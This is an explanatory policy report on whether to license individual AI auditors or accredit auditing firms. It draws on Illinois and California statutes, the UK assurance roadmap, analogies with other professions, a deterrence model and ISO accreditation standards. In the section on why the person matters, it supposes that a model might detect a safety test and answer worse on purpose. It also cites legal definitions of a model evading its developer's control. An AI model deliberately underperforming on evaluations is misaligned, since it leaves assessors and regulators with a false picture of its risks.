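# Licensing individual AI assessors or accrediting auditing firms

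## Who may assess an AI system today

An AI assessor is a person who tests, evaluates or audits an AI system, or the company behind it, for the benefit of others. Many assessors work for an assessment firm, which issues findings in its own name and may be an accounting practice, a specialist consultancy or a non-profit research group. Most of this work has been voluntary, but legislators are now making some of it compulsory. This raises questions that engineering, medicine and accounting faced long ago about who is fit to do the work and whether the state should vouch for individuals or for the organisations that employ them.

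Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. It is the first American state law to require the companies that train the most capable AI models to undergo an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already had laws aimed at the same companies, but the law firm Cooley compared the three and found no audit requirement in either state's law.

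The audit duty falls on "large frontier developers". A frontier developer trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large one also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, the company must hire an outsider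 every year to check whether it has met these obligations, including whether it has followed its own framework.

### The Illinois audit clause

Section 10(d) sets out all the rules on who may do this checking in only a few sentences. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. They must also have "demonstrated competence", which includes "experience employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

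The second requirement is worded to suit an employer. A firm can meet it by having had the right people on its payroll or under contract. The clause does not require those people to work on the audit, or even to still be at the firm. The wording is a poor fit for a lone expert with years in the field and no staff, although the Act does not limit the work to firms. Summaries of the law tend to leave out these details. Levi and colleagues write that the auditor's competence must include technical expertise in frontier model safety, and Cooley writes that auditors must have appropriate expertise. A firm whose experts all left last year would not fit either description, but it might still meet the statutory requirement.

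The clause also does not name anyone to whom the auditor must demonstrate this competence. The developer picks the auditor, so it is the first to judge whether the auditor is competent. The Attorney General could presumably bring a case against the developer later, arguing that it had hired someone unqualified and so had never obtained the audit the Act requires.

The rules on money are firmer. A developer may not hire an auditor if either holds a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. These rules prohibit the crudest abuse of the auditee-pays model but keep the model itself, in which the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor.

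The Act does not define a financial interest, so the scope of the ban is open to dispute. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) interpret it as excluding the specialist evaluation labs, many of which have research relationships with the developers. The text does not go that far. An unpaid research collaboration is not obviously a financial interest, though a paid one might be. The two columnists co-founded an AI assurance company, so they have a commercial stake in who is eligible.

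The clause mentions individual people only in its requirements for the audit report. The report must list the personnel involved, disclose any conflicts of interest they have, and be signed by the lead auditor, the named person who directs the audit and certifies its results. It must also state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the audit method. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency.

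The public should therefore get the lead auditor's name but will learn little from it, because the Act sets no qualifications for the role, such as a degree, an exam or minimum experience.

### What Illinois left out

Malackowski and Malackowski sum up the gap as "No license, certification, registry or board", and the rest of the Act supports this description. The Illinois General Assembly ordered the state agency to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, but not a list of auditors. The main civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply only to developers, including those that fail to get an audit. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and the Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

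The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs off a developer's compliance after a careless review. It also gives no official the power to stop that auditor from signing another report the following year. Other law, such as contract or fraud law, may still apply.

Guidance could fill some of these gaps, but Illinois appears to have issued none on auditors as of early December 2026, and the Act does not require the agency to write any. The agency must produce an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the law. The first is due by January 1, 2029, a year after the audit duty begins.

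### Evaluations, audits and third parties

Part of the difficulty is that the Act requires audits, while some of the best-qualified people do evaluations. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For instance, an evaluator might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. An audit checks a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria and ends in a signed conclusion. An auditor in Illinois may never put a question to a model. The work could consist largely of using records and interviews to establish whether the company ran the tests it promised in its framework, whether it ran them before release, and who approved the results.

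Testing models and attesting to compliance call for different backgrounds. Malackowski and Malackowski think the large accounting firms know how to audit an organisation against a set of controls but will have trouble fitting frontier-model expertise into that method. The evaluation labs have the technical depth, but their business is testing models, not attesting to compliance.

The Illinois General Assembly also distinguished evaluators from auditors. Under section 10(c), a large developer releasing a new model must publish a summary of how far "third-party evaluators" took part in assessing the model's risks. The Act sets no requirements for these evaluators. An outsider who tests a model for dangerous capabilities therefore faces even fewer legal requirements than the auditor who later checks whether the testing took place.

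Writers on the subject often don't distinguish audits from other kinds of assessment. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper based on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts, observes that people often use "audit" as a synonym for "assurance", the umbrella term for measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The paper's glossary includes a "technical audit", which measures a system's inputs and outputs for accuracy or bias and is an evaluation under the narrower definitions above.

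The meaning of "third party" varies even more. Groves and colleagues define a first-party assessment in their glossary as a company checking its own products or practices. A second-party assessor is an outsider with a contract with the company. A third-party assessor is an outsider with no such contract, such as one appointed by a government. By these definitions, the "third party" in the Illinois Act is a second party, because the developer hires it. Groves and colleagues accept that the distinction is not clear-cut in practice and that people call both second- and third-party assessments "independent audits". American legislators use "third party" for any outsider, paid or not, so the term does not guarantee independence.

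### From certificate to licence

A person can hold several kinds of official or semi-official standing, which differ mainly in how they affect people who lack them. Personal certification is voluntary. A body states that someone has met its requirements, usually some training and an exam, but people without the certificate may still do the work. Registration means entry on an official list. It can be voluntary or compulsory, and often requires only supplying information and paying a fee. A licence is legal permission to do work that is forbidden without it. The authority that grants it normally tests applicants first, and can later suspend or withdraw it. A disciplinary body, the board or tribunal that hears complaints against licence holders, relies on this power to suspend or withdraw licences.

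Accreditation is an authoritative body's formal recognition that an organisation is competent and impartial for a defined kind of assessment. In the United Kingdom, the national accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. Accreditors work from published standards, and ISO/IEC 42006 now covers firms that certify companies' AI management systems.

| Standing | Who holds it | May others work without it? | What entry usually takes |
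|---|---|---|---|
| Personal certification | An individual | Yes | Training and an exam |
| Registration | An individual or a firm | Depends on the law | Information and a fee |
| Licence | Usually an individual | No | Proof of competence |
| Accreditation | A firm | Yes, unless a law or a customer demands it | Assessment against a published standard |

Some statutes fit more than one row, including both laws on AI auditors that California passed in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them on September 9.

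From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. An "AI auditor" can be a person, a partnership or a corporation. To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and supplies a business name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, any relevant certifications or accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. There is no exam or minimum experience requirement. The agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

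Once registered, an auditor must make sure that the people on an audit "collectively possess" the necessary skills, so the test again applies to the team. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and strike an auditor off after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. The register has much of the legal force of a licence, because auditors cannot work without being on it, but applicants face almost no screening. The agency could change that by adopting further professional standards, including standards of competence, which registered auditors must obey.

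Accountants with a California licence, and accounting firms with a permit, satisfy the law's independence rules by following the rules of their own profession. If the agency finds that one of them has broken the law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The AI auditors in California who answer to a full licensing board for this work will therefore be accountants, who are licensed for their skill in accounting.

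The second law creates something close to accreditation, with the state as accreditor. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must, by January 1, 2028, write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". It must consider whether an applicant employs or engages people with sufficient technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of the assessed company's control. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation over failings such as misleading applications, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. But the law does not require any developer to hire a designated organisation, or to undergo an audit at all.

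The division of labour between Illinois and California is strange. Illinois will require frontier audits, but nobody will decide who is fit to perform them. California will have a compulsory register that does not test competence. It will also have a designation that does, but no developer has to use it.

Virginia may add a third design. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Virginia legislators passed HB 797, which directs a joint commission on technology to recommend legislation for licensing independent AI auditors, and a bill could follow in early 2027. The coalition, an advocacy group that gave input on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones, expects the licensed auditors to be organisations, as in California. Its article uses "licensing" loosely, however. It says the two California laws create a "state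 licensing process" for verification organisations, but one sets up a register and the other a voluntary designation.

"Accreditation" is sometimes used for people as well as organisations. Groves and colleagues reserve the word for organisations in their glossary, but report their findings under a heading about the accreditation or certification of professionals. When someone proposes to "license" or "accredit" AI auditors, it helps to find out whether a person or a firm would hold the credential, and whether those without it could still work.

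### Private credentials

Demand for assessors will probably rise before any of these rules are settled. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". For now, individuals can show competence in AI auditing only through private certificates.

In December 2023 a group of researchers and company heads launched the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors to make AI auditing a profession. Matsakis reported in *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) that it planned a code of conduct, then training curricula, and eventually a certification programme. Shea Brown, a co-founder who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, told Matsakis that the people at the heart of the process "need to be professionals" but were being overlooked while everyone talked about standards.

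Other bodies also offer credentials. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) introduced its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate in 2024. Candidates take an exam on AI law, risk and governance, and did not need a background in auditing. ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors, set stricter entry conditions for its Advanced in AI Audit credential in 2025. Candidates had to hold an established audit qualification, such as ISACA's own, before sitting the exam. ForHumanity, a non-profit that drafts audit criteria for AI systems, trains and examines people on its own schemes. BABL AI offers a course-based certificate in auditing algorithms and also competes in the market that certificate holders would enter. These bodies revise their terms, so the entry conditions at launch show each one's approach more reliably than its current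 requirements.

None of these certificates is a licence. Nobody needs a certificate to audit a frontier developer in Illinois, and losing one would not bar anyone from the work. California will require registered auditors to declare any relevant certifications and will then publish them, which may give the certificates some value as advertising.

It is also unclear how much a single exam could show about an assessor's competence. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management. They disagreed about how much of each is needed, how to apply them in practice, and who is best placed to certify people. Some also warned that certification might not make practice consistent enough to raise its quality. An exam in AI governance covers the legal part fairly well, but passing it is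 much weaker evidence that someone can judge the quality of a developer's test for bioweapons assistance.

### Four answers

If the law is going to rely on an assessor's signature, whose fitness should it check first, and how? There are four main answers.

One option is to license people. The lead assessor, and perhaps everyone who exercises judgement on the team, would have to prove their competence and could lose the right to practise. The British government's roadmap for AI assurance also starts with individuals, but with voluntary certification instead of a licence. A second option is to accredit firms, on the view that a frontier assessment needs a team, secure facilities and a method, which no individual can provide alone. A third is to do both, so that an accredited firm carries out the work and a licensed person signs it. The last is to do neither yet, because assessors still disagree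 about what good practice is, and a rule written now could lock today's methods into law and exclude some of the few people able to do the work.

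## The case for licensing individuals

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individual assessors, which it called professionalisation; certifying the methods that firms use, such as a test for bias; and having UKAS, the national accreditation body, accredit the firms. It concluded that professionalisation had the greatest potential in the near term.

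DSIT used "registration" to mean that an authority checks a person's skills and experience against professional standards, as in dentistry and law. This is stricter than registration in California, which involves almost no screening.

### Why Britain started with people

DSIT was trying to fix a market in which customers could not easily tell a good assessor from a bad one. It counted more than 500 companies and about 12,500 workers in British AI assurance in 2024, but said the quality of what they sold was unclear. Some assessors held certificates, but officials found it difficult to judge their value, and none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

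Firms also told the department that they were struggling to hire. A study by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that every AI auditor needs to understand risks, regulation, ethics and the sector under review. People who test systems need deeper technical knowledge than people who audit governance, who rely more on skills such as leadership. Firms were training auditors themselves because relevant courses were expensive and few had much practical use. "There's no university course for this," one speaker says in *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW).

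DSIT thought a recognised credential would help with both problems. Customers could see that a firm employed qualified people, and would-be assessors could see which training was worth paying for.

Certifying methods instead of individuals would make assessments more consistent and might help British firms sell abroad, since the underlying standards are international. But firms often combine methods differently for each client, and a certified method is slow to change. Certification can also be slow to get. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for cybersecurity products, it took six months to a year on average. Officials also worried that certifying a method would imply a consensus that did not exist. They thought accrediting firms could become useful later, but that too few standards existed to support it.

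The ranking is weaker support for licensing than it first appears. DSIT marked down the alternatives because the field was immature, but it raised much the same objection to regulating the profession. Officials wrote that setting up a regulated industry body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature" because it was not yet clear which skills the field needed or where its boundaries lay. They proposed starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, followed by a certification or registration scheme. The department's aims were also partly commercial, since it wanted the market to grow. It offered no evidence that certified people produce better assessments.

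Licensing could still reasonably begin with individuals, because an examiner can check whether a candidate understands statistics, knows the law and can spot a badly designed experiment, even while people in the field disagree about how to run a particular test. DSIT suggested starting with auditors, whose work is relatively mature, and treating auditing as one specialism within a wider profession. It pointed to the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a general standard of competence and commitment as well as separate specialisms.

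In *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (ICAEW, 2025), Esther Mallowah, the accountancy institute's head of tech policy, welcomed the roadmap's attention to independence, competence and ethics, which match principles in the institute's code. Mallowah added that accountants' existing assurance standards could apply to AI, though it was debatable whether they would be enough.

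### What the consortium has produced

In June 2026 the government announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, the group that would turn the plan into a profession. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the other founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. The group's initial term is one year.

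BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should deliver in that year:

- a framework of the skills assessors need
- a voluntary code of ethics, and a process for registering people who follow it
- a list of the information assessors need from the companies they assess
- recommendations on data standards and on making the framework work abroad
- recommendations on how to build the profession, including whether to certify people or register them

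BCS calls a professional register a "likely mechanism" for showing that people follow the code, so even the basic form of the credential is undecided. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, runs the consortium's industry advisory group. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), it says certification is likely to start with auditing.

The consortium seems to have published no finished code or skills framework by the end of November 2026. In September, Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, was still talking about helping to build "some of the foundations for this emerging profession". Buckley (2026) wrote in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a techUK piece dated November 30, that the group was "driving work on the profession", but mentioned no completed product.

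The consortium was only just starting work when ministers announced on July 22 that they would break up DSIT, the department that had convened it, and share out the department's functions, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026). Penketh wrote in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS was waiting to hear where in government the consortium would sit.

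BCS registers IT professionals and wants the government to require AI practitioners to register with a professional body, ideally with chartered status. It may well be right, but it would gain members and fees from a compulsory scheme. The British plan is voluntary for now, so supporters of a compulsory licence have to look to older professions for a model.

### Engineers: the seal and responsible charge

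In the United States, engineers get their licences from state boards. The details vary, but the usual route has four steps:

1. The applicant earns an accredited engineering degree.
2. They pass an exam on the fundamentals of engineering.
3. They work for about four years, normally under licensed engineers.
4. They pass a further exam in a discipline such as civil or electrical engineering.

The licensed engineer then gets a seal, a stamp with their name and licence number, to put on final drawings and reports. For many kinds of building, officials will not issue a permit without sealed plans, so one named engineer can hold up a project even when the client wants to start.

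An engineer may seal only work done under their "responsible charge", meaning that they directed and personally supervised it. They don't have to do every calculation, but they have to know the work well enough to answer for it. Sealing a stranger's drawings for a fee breaks the rules even if the drawings are sound. The engineer also can't shift the blame to others who worked on the project. After walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licence of the engineer who had sealed the drawings, despite the defence that the steel fabricator was responsible for designing the connection that failed.

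Responsible charge would suit AI assessment quite well. Illinois already requires the lead auditor to sign the report. A licensing law could also require the lead auditor to have directed the work and to be able to explain why the team ran some checks and left out others.

But most American engineers have no licence. Most states have an "industrial exemption" for engineers who work on their employer's products or facilities and do not sell engineering services to the public. An engineer designing a bridge for a city needs a licence, while one employed by a manufacturer to design dishwashers generally does not. If legislators copied this exemption for AI, they would cover outside assessors but leave out the developer's own safety testers, who often see the model first and know it best.

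One attempt to license people in computing has already failed because of the exemption. The council that writes the American engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013. Only 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings, and the council dropped it after April 2019. Software engineers could do nearly all the jobs they wanted without a licence, so hardly any of them had a reason to get one.

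### Actuaries: a reserved signature

Actuaries estimate the cost of future risks, such as the claims an insurer will have to pay. Most US actuaries do not hold a state licence, although the federal government enrols those who certify certain pension plans. State insurance law instead allows only people who meet the profession's requirements to sign a particular document.

Actuaries begin with a long series of exams, often taken over several years while working. Before signing a formal opinion, they must also meet the qualification standards of the American Academy of Actuaries, which cover education, experience and at least 30 hours of continuing education a year. To sign the annual opinion that an insurer files with its state regulator, they need further education in subjects such as insurance accounting, and three years of relevant experience under the review of an actuary already qualified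 to sign that kind of opinion.

An insurer's board appoints an actuary to review its reserves, the money set aside for claims. For a property insurer, the actuary states whether the reserves are reasonable, too low or too high, or gives a qualified opinion or no opinion. The actuary signs the statement personally, even if they work for a consulting firm or the insurer.

That last possibility looks alarming, because an employee is judging the employer. State rules for property insurers partly address this problem. A board can still dismiss a difficult actuary, but the rules make it hard to do so quietly. An insurer that replaces its appointed actuary must tell the regulator within five business days. It must then report whether the two disagreed about the opinion in the previous two years, and ask the departing actuary to say in writing whether that account is correct.

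For frontier AI, this may be the most practical of the three models. Legislators could require a license only for the lead auditor who signs the annual report and leave the rest of the field open. They would then not have to define all of AI assessment, which ranges from checking a hiring tool for bias to testing a model's knowledge of pathogens. They could also copy the rule on dismissals, so that a developer could not replace a lead auditor partway through an audit with a more agreeable one without telling the state.

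### Physicians: a licence and a specialty

An American physician finishes medical school, passes a multi-part national licensing exam, and completes at least a year of supervised training, or longer in many states. A state medical board then grants a licence to practise medicine. The licence covers every specialty, so it would permit a psychiatrist to remove an appendix.

Specialty certification is separate from the medical licence. After a residency, usually of three to seven years, a doctor can take the exams of a specialty board, such as surgery or paediatrics. The law does not normally require this certificate, but hospitals and insurers often do, and a hospital also decides which procedures each doctor may perform there. A surgeon who loses the certificate is still a licensed doctor, but one who loses the licence has to stop practising, whatever certificates they hold.

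A single AI exam cannot establish that an assessor is competent in every specialty. Someone who is excellent at testing whether a model can break into computer networks may know very little about virology. A general licence could cover what every lead assessor needs, such as experimental design, evidence, the law and professional duties, and specialty certificates could cover biology or cybersecurity. Groves and colleagues recommend something similar for AI assurance, with certification made up of modular "tracks".

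### Why the person matters

Much of the recent argument for individual licences is about the people who build AI. Sharma (2025), in the *Washington University Law Review*, proposes requiring a licence to build commercial AI products. Engineers would have to train, prove their competence and follow binding technical and ethical standards, and they could lose their livelihood if they fell below a minimum standard of care. Sharma's example is the hundreds of AI tools for COVID-19 that companies and researchers rushed to produce in 2020, some in under four weeks. Later reviews found basic errors and judged none of the tools ready for use on patients, although hospitals were already using some.

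Unlike an engineer, an assessor can't fix the model and can only report on it or refuse to sign. But much of the reasoning for licensing engineers still applies, starting with the claim that judgement is personal. Suppose an assessor tests whether a model can help someone make a virus more dangerous, and the model gives poor answers. The model may lack the knowledge, but the assessor's prompts may also have been clumsy, or a safety filter may have blocked answers that a determined user could still get. The model may also have detected the test and given worse answers as a result. Somebody has to decide how many more approaches to try, and when the team has done enough to write that the risk is low. A firm can write a procedure for this, but with a new kind of model the team will fairly quickly face decisions the procedure doesn't cover, and the answer then depends on who is in charge.

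BCS makes the same point about professions in general. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a speech in which Logan compared AI assurance with medicine, law, architecture and engineering. Logan said professionals are "expected to exercise judgment rather than simply follow instructions", and sometimes have to challenge something when doing so is awkward.

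No single person understands a whole frontier assessment, just as no single person understands a whole hospital or suspension bridge. Licensing deals with this by making one person answerable for combining other people's work. Checking that work is the harder problem. A bridge engineer can check a colleague's calculations against an established theory, but a lead assessor who relies on a colleague's biology tests may have no comparable way to check them, and so may be signing partly on trust.

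Supporters also point out that an individual keeps their licence when they change jobs. An assessor who quits over a dishonest report, or is fired for refusing to sign it, is still qualified. Suspended assessors also can't escape a suspension by moving to another firm. By contrast, a firm can keep its standing under the Illinois audit clause after the experts who earned it have left.

A few developers will probably buy most of the frontier audits, so an assessor who offended one of them could keep the licence and still lose much of the available work. American licensing also varies by state. Engineers and physicians need permission from each state where they practise, although both professions have ways to speed this up. An Illinois licence for AI assessors would be much more useful if California and New York recognised it.

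A licence holder also owes duties that an employer can't cancel. Engineering rules, for instance, commonly require engineers to notify their employer or client, and any appropriate authority, when their judgement is overruled in a way that endangers the public. Many states also restrict companies' control over doctors' clinical decisions. An article in Lawfare describes professional status for AI engineers as a "shield" against orders to breach standards by building more or faster, and stresses that independent engineers would set those standards.

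Licensing protects assessors who refuse to sign a report, because any replacement would also need a licence. Without that requirement, a manager can hand the report to someone more willing to sign. If everyone allowed to sign would be risking a licence, finding someone else becomes harder, and the refusal looks less like one employee's personal objection. A voluntary certificate gives much less protection, because the manager can use somebody without one.

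All this assumes that there are standards to cite. Sharma discusses Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, who doubts that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers when the field is so new and has so little consensus. Sharma replies that these are reasons to form a profession, because it would push the discipline to mature. That is plausible over ten or twenty years, but it is less helpful to an assessor who has to refuse an order next month. Because nobody has written the rules yet, that assessor can only say that they think the order is bad practice, which is a much weaker defence than citing a specific rule it breaks.

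### The licence as a bond

The remaining argument is that a licence gives its holder something to lose. It works like a bond, a sum of money that someone forfeits if they break a promise. In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler applied similar reasoning to law enforcers, proposing to pay them more than they could earn elsewhere so that they would lose income if they were dismissed for corruption.

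Suppose a developer wants a clean report and the lead assessor knows that the evidence doesn't support one. Let *g* be what the assessor gains by giving in, such as a bonus or simply keeping the job. Let *L* be the value of the licence to its holder, and *p* the chance of losing it over this report. Leaving aside conscience, reputation and lawsuits, the threat deters the assessor when

*p* × *L* > *g*

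The value of the licence is the extra income it brings over the rest of a career. Assume that it adds $100,000 a year for 15 years. Money later is worth less than money now, so discount it at 5% a year:

*L* = $100,000 × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $1.04 million

That would be a serious deterrent if the assessor were certain to be caught and struck off. But if the chance is 2%, the expected loss is only about $21,000, which a decent bonus would cover.

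The formula also gives the chance of losing the licence at which giving in stops paying, which is *g* ÷ *L*:

| What the assessor gains by giving in | Chance of losing the licence needed to deter them |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.9% |
| $50,000 | 4.8% |
| $100,000 | 9.6% |
| $300,000 | 28.9% |

An assessor who stands to gain $300,000 will not be deterred by a disciplinary body that catches one offender in ten. Making the licence more valuable could help in theory, but it would have to be worth $5 million to deter someone from misconduct that brings in $100,000 and carries a 2% risk of losing the licence. The usual way to raise a licence's value is to issue fewer of them, which would be a bad idea in a field already short of experts.

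So the expected loss depends almost entirely on *p*. Suppose one bad report in five comes to light, the disciplinary body opens a case on half of those, and it revokes the licence in a fifth of the cases. Then *p* is 2%. If every bad report came to light and nothing else changed, *p* would rise to 10% and the expected loss to about $104,000. Even very good detection can therefore achieve little if the body nearly always issues a reprimand.

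Some engineering mistakes are discovered because buildings crack, leak or fall down, but the mistakes of frontier AI assessors mostly don't show up this way. An assessor could wrongly report that a developer had tested a model properly for bioweapons assistance, and if nobody ever tried to misuse that model, the mistake might never surface. If misuse did expose the mistake, it would do so after a disaster that the audit was supposed to help prevent. A disciplinary body that waits for complaints would therefore be a weak deterrent, even if it took every complaint seriously.

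The board would have to look for bad reports itself. Suppose inspectors re-examine signed reports and recognise half of the bad ones they see, and the board revokes the licence in half of those cases. If they re-examine one report in ten, *p* is 2.5%, hardly better than before. If they re-examine all of them, *p* is 25% and the expected loss is about $260,000. Re-examining every report would be far too expensive in most professions. But the Illinois law probably covers only a small number of companies, each with one audit a year, so a board could do it there.

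Inspectors would need evidence of how an auditor reached a conclusion. Illinois lets developers restrict the auditor's note-taking, so an inspector who arrives a year later may find a signed conclusion and very few notes. A licensing law would need to require the auditor to keep proper working papers or the developer to preserve the documents, and to give inspectors access to them.

The ability to change jobs also matters, because it lowers *g*. An assessor fired for refusing to sign might lose $50,000 in pay if another firm hires them within three months, or $200,000 if they are out of work for a year. A 10% chance of losing the licence outweighs the smaller loss but not the larger one. A disciplinary body that is effective in a market with many employers could therefore be useless in one with three.

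The assumed $1.04 million is also too high in some cases. For someone five years from retirement, the same yearly premium is worth about $433,000. A one-year suspension costs roughly $100,000 at most.

The most awkward number is the premium, which is the difference between what an assessor earns with the licence and what they could earn without it. Frontier developers pay the same kinds of people very well. If developers' own staff don't need a licence, an assessor who is struck off could take a job at a developer and earn more than before. *L* would then be zero or less in money terms, and the threat of losing the licence would not deter misconduct, however likely detection was. Legislators could narrow this gap by also requiring a licence for whoever signs the developer's own safety reports, but that would give up part of the industrial exemption that most states still allow for engineers.

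## The case for accrediting firms

An assessor who loses a licence can work for a developer instead, but an assessment firm does not have that option. If most of its business is testing and auditing AI, and clients or the law require accreditation, losing accreditation could force it to close. A large accounting firm would lose only one line of work, although the embarrassment might drive away other clients.

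The main argument for accrediting firms is that a frontier assessment takes a team. In a note to ISO/IEC 42006, the international standard for firms that certify how companies manage AI, ISO (2025) says the work draws on skills "potentially not present in one natural person", so a firm normally appoints a group that has them all between its members. A frontier team might need a virologist, a hacker, a statistician and someone who can tell from a company's records who approved a release. A licence for the lead assessor covers only that person, whereas an accreditor can check how the firm chooses the whole team and what it does when a member leaves.

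A firm can also offer security, continuity and insurance that few individuals could. A developer has good reason not to put an unreleased model on a freelancer's laptop, but it might trust a firm with secure rooms and vetted staff. The firm keeps an assessor's working papers when the assessor changes jobs, and it can buy more insurance than a sole practitioner could afford.

Computing power is expensive too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models in a single investigation, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of California state senator Jerry McNerney. An OpenAI model had taken part in the attack METR was investigating, which involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI supplied the credits for free. So serious assessments may cost more than most individuals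 can afford, but even an organisation like METR relied on the company it was investigating.

Inspectors can learn more from a firm than from an individual assessor because a firm produces more work. If they re-examine one report in ten, chosen at random, a lead assessor who signs two reports a year has a 19% chance of having at least one re-examined that year, while a firm that issues 20 has an 88% chance. If they find a mistake caused by a bad template, they can make the firm correct it in every report that used the template. The advantage is smaller for frontier audits, since a firm may do only two or three a year. Inspectors could look at the firm's other work, but a good audit of a hiring tool is weak evidence of how the firm would handle a bioweapons test.

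Finally, accrediting a firm covers many people with one decision. DSIT's figures for the British market work out to about 25 workers per company, so an accreditor would have far fewer files to manage than a licensing board. A firm could also hire a talented physicist, who could start supervised work without first passing an exam.

### How accreditation works

Accreditation has several layers. A company sets up a management system, meaning the policies and processes it uses to run some part of its business. A certifier, which is one type of assessment firm, audits that system and issues a certificate. An accreditor then checks the certifier. Each layer has its own standards:

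| Standard | Who has to meet it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that develop, provide or use AI | The AI management system |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of any management system | Impartiality, staff, audits and decisions |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Extra rules on top of 17021-1 |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Test methods, equipment and results |
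| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | How they assess and supervise all these firms |

A firm begins by applying for accreditation to carry out named activities under named standards. The UKAS *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for the British Standards Institution (BSI), a large certifier, runs to 34 pages and sets out BSI's scope office by office. If a firm is accredited to certify quality control in factories, that accreditation doesn't cover AI.

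Next, the accreditor reviews the firm's documents. India's accreditor, NABCB, publishes the form it uses for this, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). It lists the certification standards clause by clause, with the AI requirements in red. Beside each clause, the applicant writes which of its manuals or procedures covers it, and the accreditor's team marks "yes" or "no" and adds comments. The form has space for two rounds of corrections. This stage catches firms that have no procedure for handling complaints or conflicts of interest, but a firm could pass much of it just by having well-written documents.

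The accreditor therefore also watches the firm at work. Its assessors visit the firm's offices, look at past files and sit in on an audit at a client's premises. They judge how the auditors work, for example whether they accept a manager's assurance or ask to see the record. The firm knows the assessors are coming and can send its strongest auditors, so the assessors probably see the firm at its best.

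Under ISO/IEC 17011, the people who decide on a firm's application for accreditation can't be the ones who assessed the firm. The firm has to deal with any failings the assessors found, and the accreditor may grant a narrower scope than the firm asked for.

Accreditation bodies continue to monitor firms after accrediting them. The standard allows an accreditation cycle of up to five years and requires some assessment at least every two years. UKAS normally visits every year and repeats the full assessment every fourth year. Firms must also report significant changes, such as the loss of key staff. Illinois has no equivalent rule for its auditors.

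If a firm falls short, the accreditor can suspend or withdraw its accreditation, or reduce its scope. The firm then can't issue accredited certificates for the affected work. But unless a law or a customer requires accreditation, it can still sell unaccredited ones. BSI certified companies, including KPMG Australia, to ISO/IEC 42001 before any accreditor had approved it for that work.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires

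ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025. Although it applies to firms, much of it is about individuals. A certifier must make sure that each auditor has:

- education or training equivalent to a university degree
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
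- at least ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, within the past five years and under a more experienced auditor
- up-to-date knowledge of AI and auditing

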